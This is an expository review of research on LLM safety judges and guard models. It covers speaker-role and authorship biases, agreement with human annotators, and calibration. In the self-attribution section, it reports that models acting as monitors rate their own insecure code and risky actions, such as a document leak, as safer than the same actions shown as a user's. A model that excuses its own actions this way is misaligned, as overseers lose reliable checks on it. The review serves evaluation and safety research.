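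Whether the author was labeled a person or a language model hardly affected average agreement, measured on a scale from 0 to 100. Compared with naming no author, the label "LLM" lowered agreement by 0.85 points for Mistral, 0.53 for DeepSeek Reasoner and 0.34 for Grok 2. For o3-mini, it raised agreement by 0.60 points, similar to the 0.67-point increase with the label "a person".

Nationality had a much larger effect. DeepSeek's average agreement was 6.18 points lower when the statement was attributed to "a person from China" than when it had no author. On international relations, the drop was 24.43 points for DeepSeek and 14.22 for Grok 2. DeepSeek's score for a statement supporting Taiwanese independence was 85 when the author was "a person" and 0 when the author was "a person from China". The explanation in its output was that someone from China would be expected to support the One-China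 principle.

Germani and Spitale argue that the models adopt the view they predict the author would hold. On this account, DeepSeek was rating whether the statement suited its author instead of rating the statement itself. A safety judge could make a similar mistake by labeling a text unsafe because an AI agent is not supposed to write such things, even though the policy concerned only the text's content.

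These small effects are compatible with the 17.7-point difference in *DialDefer*, which also did not measure safety. The statements here were mostly balanced, and agreement averaged over 90 when no author was named. Ratings therefore had little room to rise, and few were close to the boundary between agreement and disagreement. TruthfulQA's misconceptions are more contentious, and GPT-4o-mini had to accept or reject each one, so a slight shift could flip a close verdict.

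### A model's rating of its own actions

A text's position in a chat can also show who wrote it. Chat models read a conversation as alternating turns by the user and the model, so text in the model's turn normally comes from the model. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether this cue changes how a model rates code and actions taken with software tools. They report results for ten models but list eleven.

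In each condition, the model rated the correctness or risk of the same action on a scale from 0 to 10. In the baseline condition, the action appeared in the user's turn of a new conversation. In the "previous turn" condition, it appeared in an earlier turn by the model, and the user then asked for a rating. In the "same turn" condition, the model produced the action and rated it in a single response.

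They ran software tests to check whether the code was correct, so this part of the study did not depend on human opinion or another judge. They then calculated the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct piece of code gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. A perfect judge scores 1, and one that guesses scores 0.5.

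When GPT-5 rated its own code, its AUROC was 0.99 if the code was in the user's turn, 0.92 if it was in a previous model turn, and 0.89 if it was in the same turn as the rating. This means GPT-5 ranked about 1, 8 and 11 in 100 pairs wrongly, respectively. These figures are for one model on one coding task, not an average across all the models.

GPT-5 had raised its ratings mainly for incorrect code. If it had raised all its ratings by one point, the AUROC would have stayed the same because the order of the ratings would not have changed. That could still cause harm in a system that accepted all code above a fixed score, but the operator could correct for it by raising the threshold. Once the ratings of correct and incorrect code overlap, no threshold can fully separate them.

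The researchers found similar shifts in safety judgments. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve insecure code when it appeared as their own work. In tests with office email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents at 9 or 10 in the baseline condition and at 0 when the leak was attributed to the model itself. Shifts this large in the opposite direction were 5 to 10 times less common. Letting a model reason more did not consistently reduce the bias.

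Simply telling a model who wrote the code had little effect. The researchers put the same insecure code in the user's turn and told the model that it had written the code, that another model had, or nothing about the author. Average scores typically differed by half a point or less. Germani and Spitale's results also suggest that models don't favor text they are told they wrote. Three of the four models they tested agreed slightly less with a statement when told it was their own.

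The bias was also much weaker when a model rated another model's work. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the same GPT-5 code in the same formats and had an AUROC of 0.99 whether the code appeared in the user's turn or in Claude's own. This control is useful because the conditions differ in more than authorship. For instance, the baseline prompt presents a "proposed" patch, whereas code in the model's turn looks finished. If that difference alone lowered GPT-5's accuracy, it should have lowered Claude's as well.

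In the tests of computer use, however, some models gave lower risk ratings when a ready-made action appeared in their own turn, even though they had not produced it. The researchers also left out cases where a model refused to accept that it had taken a harmful action or replaced the action with a safer one. This makes sense for comparing ratings of the same action, but it makes the results less useful for estimating how often the problem would arise in use.

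Developers who test a monitor on a fixed collection of other models' actions could therefore overestimate how well it will judge its own. Khullar and colleagues recommend copying the action into a new conversation, which is easy but takes more compute because the model has to process the text again. A guard model that reads a transcript of someone else's conversation already works much like their baseline. Their results concern models that review themselves and don't show that such a guard favors agents over users.

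### Actors and observers

In psychology, actor-observer asymmetry is the tendency to blame one's own failures on circumstances and other people's failures on their character or ability. Someone who arrives late might blame traffic, while the person waiting might think the latecomer is lazy. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, looked for a similar pattern in language models.

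They had GPT-5.1 write 200 descriptions of failures that could plausibly have either an internal or an external cause. For example, code that takes too long to run might contain an error or be waiting for a slow server. Half the descriptions involved a human and an agent, and half involved two agents. Six models judged each failure twice, once as the agent that had carried out the task and once as an outside reviewer. Only the system prompt, the developer's opening instructions to the model, changed between the two judgments.

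The models changed their explanation in 6 to 33 of the 100 human-agent cases and 26 to 39 of the 100 agent-agent cases. Some of these flips may have been random, especially since the researchers deliberately chose close cases. But random flips should go in both directions equally often, and these did not. In 22 of the human-agent cases, GPT-5 blamed circumstances when it was the actor and blamed the agent when it was the reviewer, while it did the reverse in only one. Subtracting the reverse flips leaves a net effect of 4 to 26 cases per 100, depending on the model and the type of case.

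The descriptions had no correct answer, so the test can show that a judge is inconsistent but not which of its two verdicts is wrong. Li and colleagues also built a test in which the cause of each failure was known. An agent had to answer a question from documents that another program had retrieved. They classed the cause as external if the documents lacked the necessary evidence, and internal if the evidence was there but the agent answered wrongly. Three models changed their explanations in 18 to 53 percent of cases on financial questions and 25 to 32 percent on database questions. But the researchers had cast the models as a "defensive" executor and a "critical" observer, so some of this inconsistency came from following instructions.

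The researchers then trained a small model to state its first reaction, argue against it and settle on a cause that fits the evidence. A change of role flipped 12.4 percent of its verdicts on the financial questions and 21.9 percent on the database questions. These rates were lower than those of the larger models in the same test.

Assigning a role in the system prompt seems to have had a larger effect in this study than stating authorship did in *Self-Attribution Bias*. This may be because Li and colleagues made models choose between two plausible causes, so a slight preference could flip the verdict, while Khullar and colleagues asked for a score from 0 to 10. Judgments of blame may also depend more on perspective than judgments of risk do. Farzi and colleagues likewise found a larger effect on blame than on detecting an attack.

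### Self-recognition, agreement with the user and conversational framing

One explanation for self-attribution bias is that a model recognizes its own work. This fits the coding results, where neither authorship nor position alone caused the bias. GPT-5 judged its own code accurately in the user's turn, and Claude judged GPT-5's code accurately in Claude's own turn. The bias appeared when GPT-5's code was in GPT-5's turn. Recognition may mean only that the text is highly predictable to the model that wrote it, which earlier researchers have linked to models' preference for their own answers. Recognition can't explain why a judge is more lenient toward a Wikipedia editor called "Me", since the judge did not write that editor's messages.

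Agreement with the user is a better explanation for the "Me" experiment. When a user submits a conversation in which one speaker is called "Me", the model is likely to assume that speaker is the user. Models often side with their users, a tendency known as sycophancy. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) studied this tendency using multiple-choice questions on which two models disagreed. It presented the second model's answer to the first model, either as an objection from the user or alongside the first model's own answer, and asked the first model to choose. The models accepted the other answer more often when it came as the user's objection. Casual objections were more persuasive than formal critiques, even when the casual objections gave little or no reason.

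Sycophancy doesn't explain self-attribution bias, however. A sycophantic model should rate an action more favorably when it appears in the user's turn, as it did in the baseline condition, but Khullar and colleagues found that models rated it less favorably there. The two tendencies can also have opposite effects in a single conversation. A model may overrate its own answer when the user asks for a neutral score but abandon a correct answer when the user objects.

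A broader explanation is conversational framing, meaning that a model answers differently when a claim is part of a dialogue, whoever the speaker is. The main comparison in *DialDefer* fits this explanation because the dialogue had no identifiable user for the model to please. But framing alone doesn't predict whether agreement will rise or fall, and the published results include both. It also doesn't explain why the label "LLM" lowered agreement much more than "User" raised it.

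These explanations predict different behavior from a safety judge. If self-recognition were the main cause, the judge would be lenient only toward its own output, and using a different model as the judge would help. If sycophancy were the cause, it would be lenient toward whoever seemed to be asking, and removing first-person labels would help. If the dialogue format were the cause, its verdict could change even when two strangers were speaking, and the operator would have to test it on dialogues.

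### The missing experiment on safety labels

A direct test of the role effect would show a safety judge the same texts once as a user's messages and once as an agent's, then compare its labels with human safety labels for each role. None of these studies did this, as the following comparison shows:

| Study | What changed | What the judge decided | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rabbani and colleagues | Statement or speaker; speaker's label | Whether an answer was correct | Known answers; Reddit users' verdicts |
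| Farzi and colleagues | A username became "Me" | Whether an attack occurred, and who was responsible | Human labels for attacks |
| Germani and Spitale | Stated author | How far it agreed with a text | None |
| Khullar and colleagues | User's turn or the model's own | Correctness of code; risk of an action | Software tests; the researchers' risk estimates for some actions |
| Li and colleagues | Judge's own role | Cause of a failure | None in the main test |
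| Kim and Khashabi | User's objection or side-by-side choice | Which answer was correct | Known answers |

Only Khullar and colleagues asked directly about safety, and their judges rated an action that appeared in the judge's own turn, whereas a guard model usually reads a conversation between two other parties. The Wikipedia study is closer to that arrangement and has human labels for attacks, but those labels describe the original discussions, and nobody asked the annotators whether the same message was worse when an AI agent had written it.

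The 15.9-point shift in *DialDefer* therefore can't be used to estimate how much the speaker's role changes safety labels. The shift is in a deference score, and the study usually changed the whole form of the question. The human answers in that study also did not need to vary with the speaker, whereas a safety policy may require a different label for each role.

### Separating a justified role effect from a bias

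An invented example shows how researchers could make the comparison. Suppose they collect 200 messages that either a user or an agent could plausibly have written, such as questions about household chemicals. A safety judge and a group of human annotators label every message in both roles under the same policy. They call the following shares unsafe:

| | As user | As agent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
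| Judge | 35% | 60% | +25 points |
| Humans | 40% | 50% | +10 points |
| Judge minus humans | −5 points | +10 points | +15 points |

The judge's rate rises by 25 points when "User" becomes "Agent". The human rate rises by 10 points, so human standards account for 10 of the judge's 25 points and leave 15 unexplained:

unexplained role effect = (60 − 35) − (50 − 40) = 15 points

The bottom row shows where the 15 points come from. The judge's flag rate is 5 points below the annotators' for user messages and 10 points above it for agent messages. Changing a threshold shared by both roles can't correct both errors. If the judge gives scores, the operator could set separate thresholds for users and agents.

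In this example, part of the 25-point change is legitimate because the policy holds agents to a stricter standard, and the rest is bias. Without the human labels, a researcher might attribute the whole change to one or the other.

Researchers also need to compare the labels message by message, because the totals do not show whether the judge changed the right ones. Suppose every change is from safe to unsafe, so that the judge changes 50 labels and the humans change 20. If the judge's 50 include all 20 of the humans' changes, it has made 30 unnecessary changes. If they include none, it has made 50 unnecessary changes and missed 20 necessary ones. The unexplained effect is 15 points in both cases.

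The overlap also affects the precision of the estimate. With 200 messages, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 10 to 20 points if the overlap were full, and from about 7 to 23 if there were none. Both intervals exclude zero, but a study of this size could easily miss an unexplained effect of 5 points.

The human change may also be unjustified. *A moral Turing test* found that people's agreement with moral judgments written by language models depended on who they thought the author was, especially in complex personal dilemmas. Annotators might also judge a message more harshly because they dislike AI, even if the policy sets the same standard for everyone. In that case, the 10 points would be a bias the humans share with the judge, and all 25 points would be errors under the policy.

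Researchers could check for this by repeating the test under two policies, one stating that the speaker is irrelevant and the other specifying what users may write but agents may not. Under the first policy, the role should not affect the judge's or the humans' labels. Under the second, it should change both, but only on messages the stricter rule covers. If the judge's labels shift by 25 points under both policies, the shift comes from the word "Agent" rather than the rules.

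### What else must stay the same

The message must be identical in both roles, including its punctuation and any "I" or "you". Some messages will sound odd from one of the speakers. For example, a complaint about sore knees might get an unusual label when it is attributed to an agent, because it makes no sense coming from software. Annotators can screen out such messages before the test, but the result will then apply only to messages that suit both roles.

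The surrounding conversation also has to stay the same. A researcher could put the same neutral user message before the test message in both conditions, so that only the label of the last speaker changes. When that label is "user", the conversation has two user messages in a row, which some guards may not accept. Researchers can give a general-purpose judge the whole conversation as a quoted transcript. For a guard with a fixed format, they can vary the opening message to see whether the role effect depends on it.

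With a general-purpose judge, the transcript should always be in the user's turn, because putting the agent's message in the judge's own turn would mix the role effect with self-attribution bias. The message should also come from a person or from a model unrelated to the judge, because a judge might recognize its own writing. A third condition with the neutral label "Speaker" would help show whether the judge is stricter on agents or more lenient toward users.

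The policy, the judge's version, the temperature and the threshold must be the same for both roles. If the instructions tell the judge to assess "the user's request" in one condition and "the agent's answer" in the other, they may change the task along with the speaker. Researchers also need to measure how often individual labels change when the judge is rerun on the same input, as a baseline for how often they change with the role.

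Annotators should read the same policy, conversation and speaker labels as the judge. If one person sees the same message from both a user and an agent, they may remember their first answer and repeat it, or guess the purpose of the experiment and change their answer. Researchers can avoid this by randomly assigning each annotator only one version of each message. Several people should label each version, since otherwise a disagreement between two annotators could be mistaken for an effect of the speaker's role.

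## Comparisons with human annotators

Human labels are the basis for any claim that a judge is accurate, and for deciding whether a role effect is justified or a bias. But people disagree with one another, and their labels depend on how researchers collect them.

### How researchers make a reference label

Researchers usually write guidelines, ask several people to label each text independently, and then combine their answers into one reference label. Some take a majority vote, which takes little work but gives a text that two of three annotators called unsafe the same label as one that all three did. Others use adjudication, in which a more experienced annotator settles the disputed cases. An adjudicator can give reasons, but the label then depends on one person's reading of the guidelines.

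Annotators spend very different amounts of time on a label. Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, had students with a background in AI label 160 records of AI agents at work, two students per record. Each student spent two hours on the task, or about 90 seconds per record. The annotators in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) spent 24 to 36 minutes on each customer-service conversation, partly because they traced every speech-recognition error through the transcript. Quick labels are more likely to contain mistakes, and a judge that disagrees with a mistaken label is marked wrong even when its verdict is correct.

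The label also depends on what annotators can see. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) used an archive of comments from news websites. The original raters saw each comment alone and called 7.2 percent of one set of replies toxic. A second group, who also saw the comment being answered, called only 1.2 percent of the same replies toxic. A judge could agree well with one group and poorly with the other.

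Having several annotators reduces random error. In the same archive, replies to toxic comments were 2.39 times as likely to be toxic as other replies when the labels came from all of a comment's raters. The ratio fell to 1.63 when the labels came from one rater drawn at random, because individual mistakes made the difference look smaller.

A reference label should also be independent of the models it is used to test. For *AICompanionBench*, Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma (2026) had one annotator sort 2,123 conversations with Replika, an AI companion app, into eight kinds of harm and a "no-harm" category. The annotator then revised the labels while able to see the predictions of 20 models. The best of those models matched the revised labels about 85 percent of the time, but some of that agreement may come from the annotator deferring to the models.

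### Why agreement between people is the yardstick

A judge that agrees with annotators on 78 percent of texts may be about as good as a person if two annotators agree with each other 80 percent of the time. It would be much worse than a person on the answers about child sexual abuse that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant collected, where two annotators agreed 97 percent of the time.

Suppose every text has a correct label, each annotator finds it 90 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong:

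0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent

If each annotator is right 90 percent of the time, a judge with the same accuracy would agree with each annotator 82 percent of the time. A perfect judge would agree 90 percent of the time, since each annotator is wrong on the other 10 percent. A judge can therefore agree with annotators more often than they agree with each other.

The perfect judge would score even higher against a majority vote of three such annotators, because the vote is right 97.2 percent of the time. To make the comparison with human–human agreement fair, researchers should measure the judge's agreement with individual annotators too.

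In the study by Jia and colleagues, the two students who labeled each record agreed on 128 of 160, or 80.0 percent. The judge, GPT-5.4, matched the individual students' labels in 250 of 320 comparisons, or 78.1 percent. On the 128 records where the students agreed, it gave their label 109 times, or 85.2 percent. This last figure is higher than the students' 80.0 percent, but it excludes the 32 records on which they disagreed. On each of those, the judge matched exactly one student, whatever label it gave.

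With only 160 records, the 80.0 percent figure has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so GPT-5.4 may be slightly worse or slightly better than a student at this task.

### Agreement in four studies

Two other studies compared judges' ratings of model-written text with people's. *Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Annotators and judges scored both the reasoning and the answers from 1 to 5 on 20 safety principles, with 4 or more counting as unsafe. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rewording or translating a harmful request changes how often chatbots comply.

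| Study | Question | Sample | Human–human | Judge–human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Did an agent act safely throughout a task? | 160 records, two annotators each | 80.0% agreement | 78.1% agreement |
| Li and colleagues | Does a text seriously violate a principle? | 80 texts, 20 principles, three annotators | Kappa 0.62 (reasoning), 0.68 (answers) | Kappa 0.71 (reasoning), 0.74 (answers) |
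| Zhou and colleagues | Does a response give useful help with harm? | 185 responses, one annotator | None | Kappa 0.86 |
| Ren and colleagues | Which of nine categories fits a conversation? | 2,123 conversations, one annotator | None | Kappa 0.59 |

The rows cannot be ranked because the first reports raw agreement and the others report Cohen's kappa. If both the students and the judge had called half the records unsafe, 80.0 percent agreement would correspond to a kappa of 0.60. With a less even split, kappa would be lower.

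The mix of safe and unsafe texts also affects kappa. A judge that mislabels 7 percent of unsafe responses and 7 percent of safe ones has a kappa of 0.86 if half the responses are unsafe, but only about 0.64 if 8 percent are. Zhou and colleagues deliberately included many unsafe responses in their sample of 185. In a separate check on 250 responses, of which about 8 percent were unsafe, their judge and a second one agreed 95.2 percent of the time and had a kappa of 0.67.

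The kappa of 0.86 measures agreement between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and one person who had not seen its labels. Kappa was 0.92 on English responses, 0.82 on Chinese responses and 0.81 on responses that mixed the two languages. The results are encouraging, but there was no second annotator, so it is unknown whether two people would have agreed with each other more or less than this.

The 0.59 in *AICompanionBench* is the agreement between the category the 20 models most often chose and the annotator's first labels, before the revision. A conversation can be both aggressive and manipulative, but the annotator had to choose one category, so some disagreements are about the kind of harm and not whether there was any. The researchers also deliberately chose hard conversations. Of the 2,295 they initially selected, 1,595 had split six screening models four to two.

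Ren and colleagues also used a definition of harm that depends on the speaker. Under it, a conversation is unsafe if the companion raises a harmful topic, or if the user raises one and the companion goes along with it. But the conversations came from screenshots, and software identified the speakers by the position of the message bubbles, attributing any lone bubble to the companion. Some user messages may therefore be labeled as the companion's, which could change the correct verdict.

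In *Chain of Risk*, the judges agreed with people more often than people agreed with each other. This can happen when a judge makes fewer careless errors than the annotators, as in the example of the perfect judge. Such errors are likely here because each annotator had to give 1,600 scores, many of them for long reasoning texts. The estimates are uncertain, however, because there were only 80 texts and the 20 scores for each text are related.

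The two judges in that study also agreed with each other more than the annotators did, with kappas of 0.72 and 0.75. Jia and colleagues similarly found that most pairs of judges agreed on more than 85 percent of records. Higher agreement may mean that models apply a policy more carefully than people do, but it may also mean that they make the same misreadings.

### Is it safe to hand a call to a human?

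The largest gap between judges and people comes from the voice-agent study. Singh and colleagues compared GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 with three annotators on 242 customer-service conversations, about half from telecom and half from retail. All used the same rubric. One measure covered the safety of irreversible actions, and another, called safety recall, covered how many safety events the scorer recorded. The average scores were:

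| | People | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom: irreversible actions | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Telecom: safety recall | 0.86 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Retail: irreversible actions | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Retail: safety recall | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

Singh and colleagues conclude that human annotators recorded far more safety events than the model judges did, especially in telecom. They trace much of the gap to calls that the AI agent transferred to a human employee. A transfer may be the safe and correct step, for example when a customer's SIM card is locked. The judges sometimes credited the agent for transferring the call and sometimes penalized it for not finishing the job, while the annotators could use the circumstances of the call to decide whether the transfer was right. The researchers add that a necessary transfer is hard to describe unambiguously in a rubric.

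This explanation is hard to reconcile with the description of people as stricter on safety. If annotators gave agents credit for handovers, their higher scores mean that they found the agents safer, not that they noticed more dangers. An operator would need a clearer rubric to fix a misunderstanding about handovers, but human reviewers to catch missed dangers. Adding a rule on handovers and scoring the same calls again would show how much of the gap the rule closes.

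Disagreement among the annotators cannot explain the telecom gap. Every annotator averaged at least 0.77 on both safety measures in telecom, while the judges averaged around 0.2. The annotators disagreed much more on other measures, such as how many turns an agent needed to recover from a speech-recognition error. In one telecom setting, their averages were 1.3, 2.0 and 4.9 turns.

In retail, the gap depends partly on the annotator. The human scores in the table come only from the first annotator. In one retail setting, another annotator's safety recall was 0.44, below GPT-4.1's score of about 0.49. The third annotator's retail scores were identical in all three settings, which suggests a copying error. Some human recall scores exceeded 1, which is impossible for a proportion. The study compares average scores, so it doesn't measure how often a judge and a person agreed about a particular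 call.

### Judges on data unlike their test data

Developers often validate a judge on a fixed set of responses, and other researchers then use it on new models, subjects and prompting methods. *A Coin Flip for Safety* examined how these changes affect the judge's accuracy. People scored 6,642 responses from 1 (harmless) to 5 (full compliance with a harmful request), and a score of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers labeled 2,370 responses themselves and hired annotators for the other 4,272. They checked 90 of the hired annotators' labels and agreed on whether the response was harmful in 95 percent of cases.

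They then tested four judges on 2,746 of these responses, half of them harmful, so that guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Accuracy varied with each of three changes:

- The model that wrote the response: with unmodified requests, the HarmBench classifier was right about 45 percent of responses from Llama-3.1-8B and 58 percent of those from Gemma-3-27B.
- The prompting method: on responses from Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC of a judge called JailJudge ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, where 0.5 is chance.
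- The subject of the request: the judges averaged 57 percent accuracy overall and 70 percent on the 41 requests they handled best. The researchers chose those requests after seeing the results, so the judges would probably do less well on new responses to them.

The title describes a deliberately difficult sample. The researchers asked people to label only responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. This removed most of the plain refusals, which judges usually get right. If judges correctly labeled 900 plain refusals and 57 percent of another 100 responses, their overall accuracy would be about 96 percent, even though they did little better than chance on the responses that matter most to a jailbreak study.

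People found only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged responses (22 percent) harmful, according to the paper's counts, although its text swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless. The sample does not cover harmful responses that StrongREJECT missed, because nobody labeled the responses it had classified as safe.

Some of the errors may come from different definitions of harm. The annotators counted a response as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would not work. They also counted partial answers with heavy caveats as harmful. A judge whose criterion is whether a response would help someone cause harm could reasonably reach a different verdict in both cases.

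The judges tended to fail on the same responses. Three of the four were 51 to 59 percent accurate overall but only 17 to 30 percent accurate on responses that all the other judges got wrong. On some requests, the judges were almost unanimous and usually contradicted the human label. A vote among these judges would therefore leave many of their errors uncorrected.

### Comments that say "you"

A judge's disagreements with people can follow a pattern that doesn't show in an overall agreement figure. Yue and Vance compared Claude Haiku 5.5 with crowd raters on 1.25 million news comments. They counted a comment as toxic if at least half its raters, usually four people, called it toxic. Among comments that were not toxic by this standard, Haiku flagged 12 percent of those without a second-person word such as "you" or "your", and 51 percent of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged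 6 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second.

Haiku also had a lower threshold than the crowd, flagging 22 percent of all comments while the crowd called 7.6 percent toxic. But the pattern remained when the researchers made each of seven language models flag the same share of comments as the crowd. Depending on the model, they were then 3.3 to 5.1 times as likely to flag a non-toxic comment with at least four second-person words as one with none.

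To test whether the word "you" was itself responsible, the researchers changed it to "they" and adjusted related words to match. Haiku flagged a recommendation that "you" read an awesome article as toxic, but did not flag the same recommendation with "they". Among non-toxic comments with four or more second-person words, the edit lowered the share that Haiku flagged by 12 percentage points, less than a third of the 39-point gap between these comments and those with no such words. Much of the rest probably comes from things that accompany direct address, such as disagreement or reproach.

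The crowd labels are not always convincing either. No rater called "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child" toxic, although many people would take it as an insult. Haiku flagged it but accepted the version with "they". A policy against personal attacks could justify the different verdicts, since insulting someone directly differs from insulting a third person. But such a policy cannot explain the whole pattern. Among comments that no rater marked as toxic or placed in a related category, such as insults, Haiku's flag rate still rose from 8 percent without "you" to 43 percent with four or more second-person words.

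This error can create a false trend because people use "you" more often deep in a thread, where they are replying to each other. By Haiku's labels, toxicity rose by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply, but by the crowd's labels it fell by 0.12 points. Showing Haiku the comment being answered made the false rise larger.

Toxicity rose with reply depth under Haiku's labels but fell under the crowd's and Gemma 3 27B's, even though Haiku agreed more closely with the crowd than Gemma did. Haiku's kappa with the crowd was 0.31 when the researchers asked it for a score from 0 to 100 and matched its flag rate to the crowd's. Gemma's kappa was 0.26.

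Haiku also over-flagged "you" on Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia discussion pages, but not in conversations with chatbots. The result is therefore a reason for caution when judging arguments between people, but it can't be used to estimate how a chatbot filter will behave.

### When people see harm differently

Some disagreement among annotators reflects who they are. For *Just a Strange Pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 people of different genders, ages and ethnicities to rate 1,000 AI-generated images, with an average of about 32 people per image. Raters scored how harmful they found each image and how harmful they thought others would find it. They generally expected more harm to others than to themselves, and the size of the difference varied between demographic groups.

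Many of the annotators' reasons did not fit the study's categories of bias, violence and sexual content. They objected to distorted faces, poor image quality and pictures that did not match the prompt. One found an image frightening because its red paint looked like blood. Such comments may reveal harms that the policy overlooks, or the annotators may have been answering a different question from the one the researchers asked.

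The study concerns images, so its figures do not apply to text. A third of the annotators left no comments, while 14 percent left more than 20 each, so the comments overrepresent some people's views. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research showing that annotators' social and political attitudes also affect their labels, including when they label hate speech and toxic language.

### Keeping every vote or settling on one answer

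The reference label from a small panel may depend on who is on it. Suppose 40 percent of people would call a text unsafe. A randomly chosen panel of three would label it unsafe by majority vote 35 percent of the time. Two such panels would give it different labels 46 percent of the time, even if every annotator were careful and consistent. A judge that disagreed with one panel might therefore agree with the other.

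Wang and colleagues argue that evaluations should preserve this variety instead of treating it as noise. A single label doesn't show whether annotators disagreed or who was outvoted. If a text offends mainly the group it describes, and few annotators belong to that group, a majority vote will usually call it safe. Keeping the individual votes lets an operator protect that group by setting a lower threshold for flagging text as unsafe. It also makes evaluations fairer to judges, because contradicting a 2–1 vote is weaker evidence of an error than contradicting a unanimous one.

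One argument for giving each text a single correct label is that a filter must either block a message or let it through, and users can reasonably expect the same rule to apply to everyone. If the policy prohibits instructions for violence, the label should depend on whether a text contains them, not on how many people find it upsetting. An annotator who overlooks the instructions has made a mistake, and preserving that vote as a perspective would only add error. Chouldechova and colleagues' example of a reference standard, an expert's ruling on whether a response broke company policy, fits this view.

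Which argument is stronger depends on why people disagree. If they misread the text, more training or adjudication should help. If they interpret the policy differently, as with the transferred phone calls, whoever wrote it should clarify it and have the affected texts relabeled. Neither remedy works when people understand both the text and the rule but disagree about what counts as degrading or frightening. The policy's author can still choose one answer, but that choice is a value judgment, even if an expert supplies the label.

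Researchers can keep the individual votes and still apply a single policy, because they can use the votes to derive a majority label, a stricter label or a separate result for each group. If they keep only the majority label, they cannot recover the votes. They can also report a judge's accuracy separately for unanimous and divided texts. On the agent records, GPT-5.4 was 85.2 percent accurate where the students agreed. Where they disagreed, its accuracy cannot be meaningfully measured until someone decides which student was right.

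## Calibrating scores and correcting unsafe rates with human labels

Researchers can use human labels to evaluate a judge, to adjust its scores so they are better calibrated, and to correct a reported unsafe rate for the judge's known errors. The last two uses require labels on texts like those the judge will handle.

### From a label to a probability

Before writing a token, a language model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. Higher logits mean more probable tokens. Llama Guard's first output token is its verdict, so a researcher can take the logits of "safe" and "unsafe" at that position, ignore all the others, and convert the pair into a probability:

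P(unsafe) = eᵘ / (eᵘ + eˢ)

Here u is the logit of "unsafe" and s is the logit of "safe". If u is 3 and s is 1, the probability is about 0.88. Only the difference matters, so logits of 12 and 10 give the same probability. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same method for guards that answer "yes" or "no", or "harmful" or "unharmful".

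The method requires the judge's logits, which companies often withhold when they offer a judge as an online service. It is also less dependable when the judge writes out its reasoning before scoring, because the score can change with the reasoning.

### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

Expected calibration error (ECE) compares a guard's confidence with its accuracy. Confidence here means the probability of the label the guard chose, so a text with a 0.2 probability of being unsafe gets the label "safe" with a confidence of 0.8. Researchers sort the texts into bins by confidence, measure the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps:

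ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

N is the number of texts and n_b is the number in bin b, so bins with more texts get more weight. Liu and colleagues use 15 bins of equal width.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability that text i is unsafe, and yᵢ is 1 if the human label is "unsafe" and 0 if it is "safe". Lower values are better for both measures.

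Suppose a guard scores ten texts. It gives five of them 0.9, and four of those are unsafe. It gives the other five 0.2, and two of those are unsafe. In the first group, confidence is 0.9 and accuracy is 0.8. In the second, confidence is 0.8 and accuracy is 0.6. The calibration error is therefore 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15, and the Brier score is

(4 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.9² + 2 × 0.8² + 3 × 0.2²) / 10 = 0.225

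Two other guards could score the same ten texts differently:

| Scores for the two groups | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.225 |
| 0.8 and 0.4 | 0 | 0.200 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0 | 0.240 |

The second guard's scores match the share of unsafe texts in each group. The third gives every text a score of 0.6, the overall share of unsafe texts, so it has no calibration error but can't tell the groups apart. It has the worst Brier score of the guards because the Brier score also depends on how well a guard's scores separate safe texts from unsafe ones.

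Calibration error can also miss mistakes that cancel out. Suppose a guard labels 100 texts unsafe and 100 safe, all with a confidence of 0.9, and is right about 80 of the first group and all of the second. Its 90 percent accuracy matches its confidence, so its calibration error is zero. Yet only 80 percent of the texts to which it gave a 0.9 probability of being unsafe are unsafe. An operator who sets a threshold on the probability of "unsafe" should therefore bin the texts by that probability instead of by confidence.

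### Nine guards in 2024

Liu and colleagues measured the calibration of nine guards on 12 datasets. On ordinary prompts, average calibration error ranged from 14.4 percent for WildGuard to 28.5 percent for the first Llama Guard. On responses, it ranged from 11.4 percent for MD-Judge to 28.0 percent for one version of the HarmBench classifier.

The researchers mainly conclude that guards tend to be overconfident. On the prompts they examined most closely, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their labels with over 90 percent confidence. But overconfidence can't fully explain some of the largest calibration errors. Confidence can't go above 100 percent, so in any bin it can exceed accuracy by no more than the bin's error rate. Overconfidence can therefore add no more to the calibration error than the guard's overall error rate.

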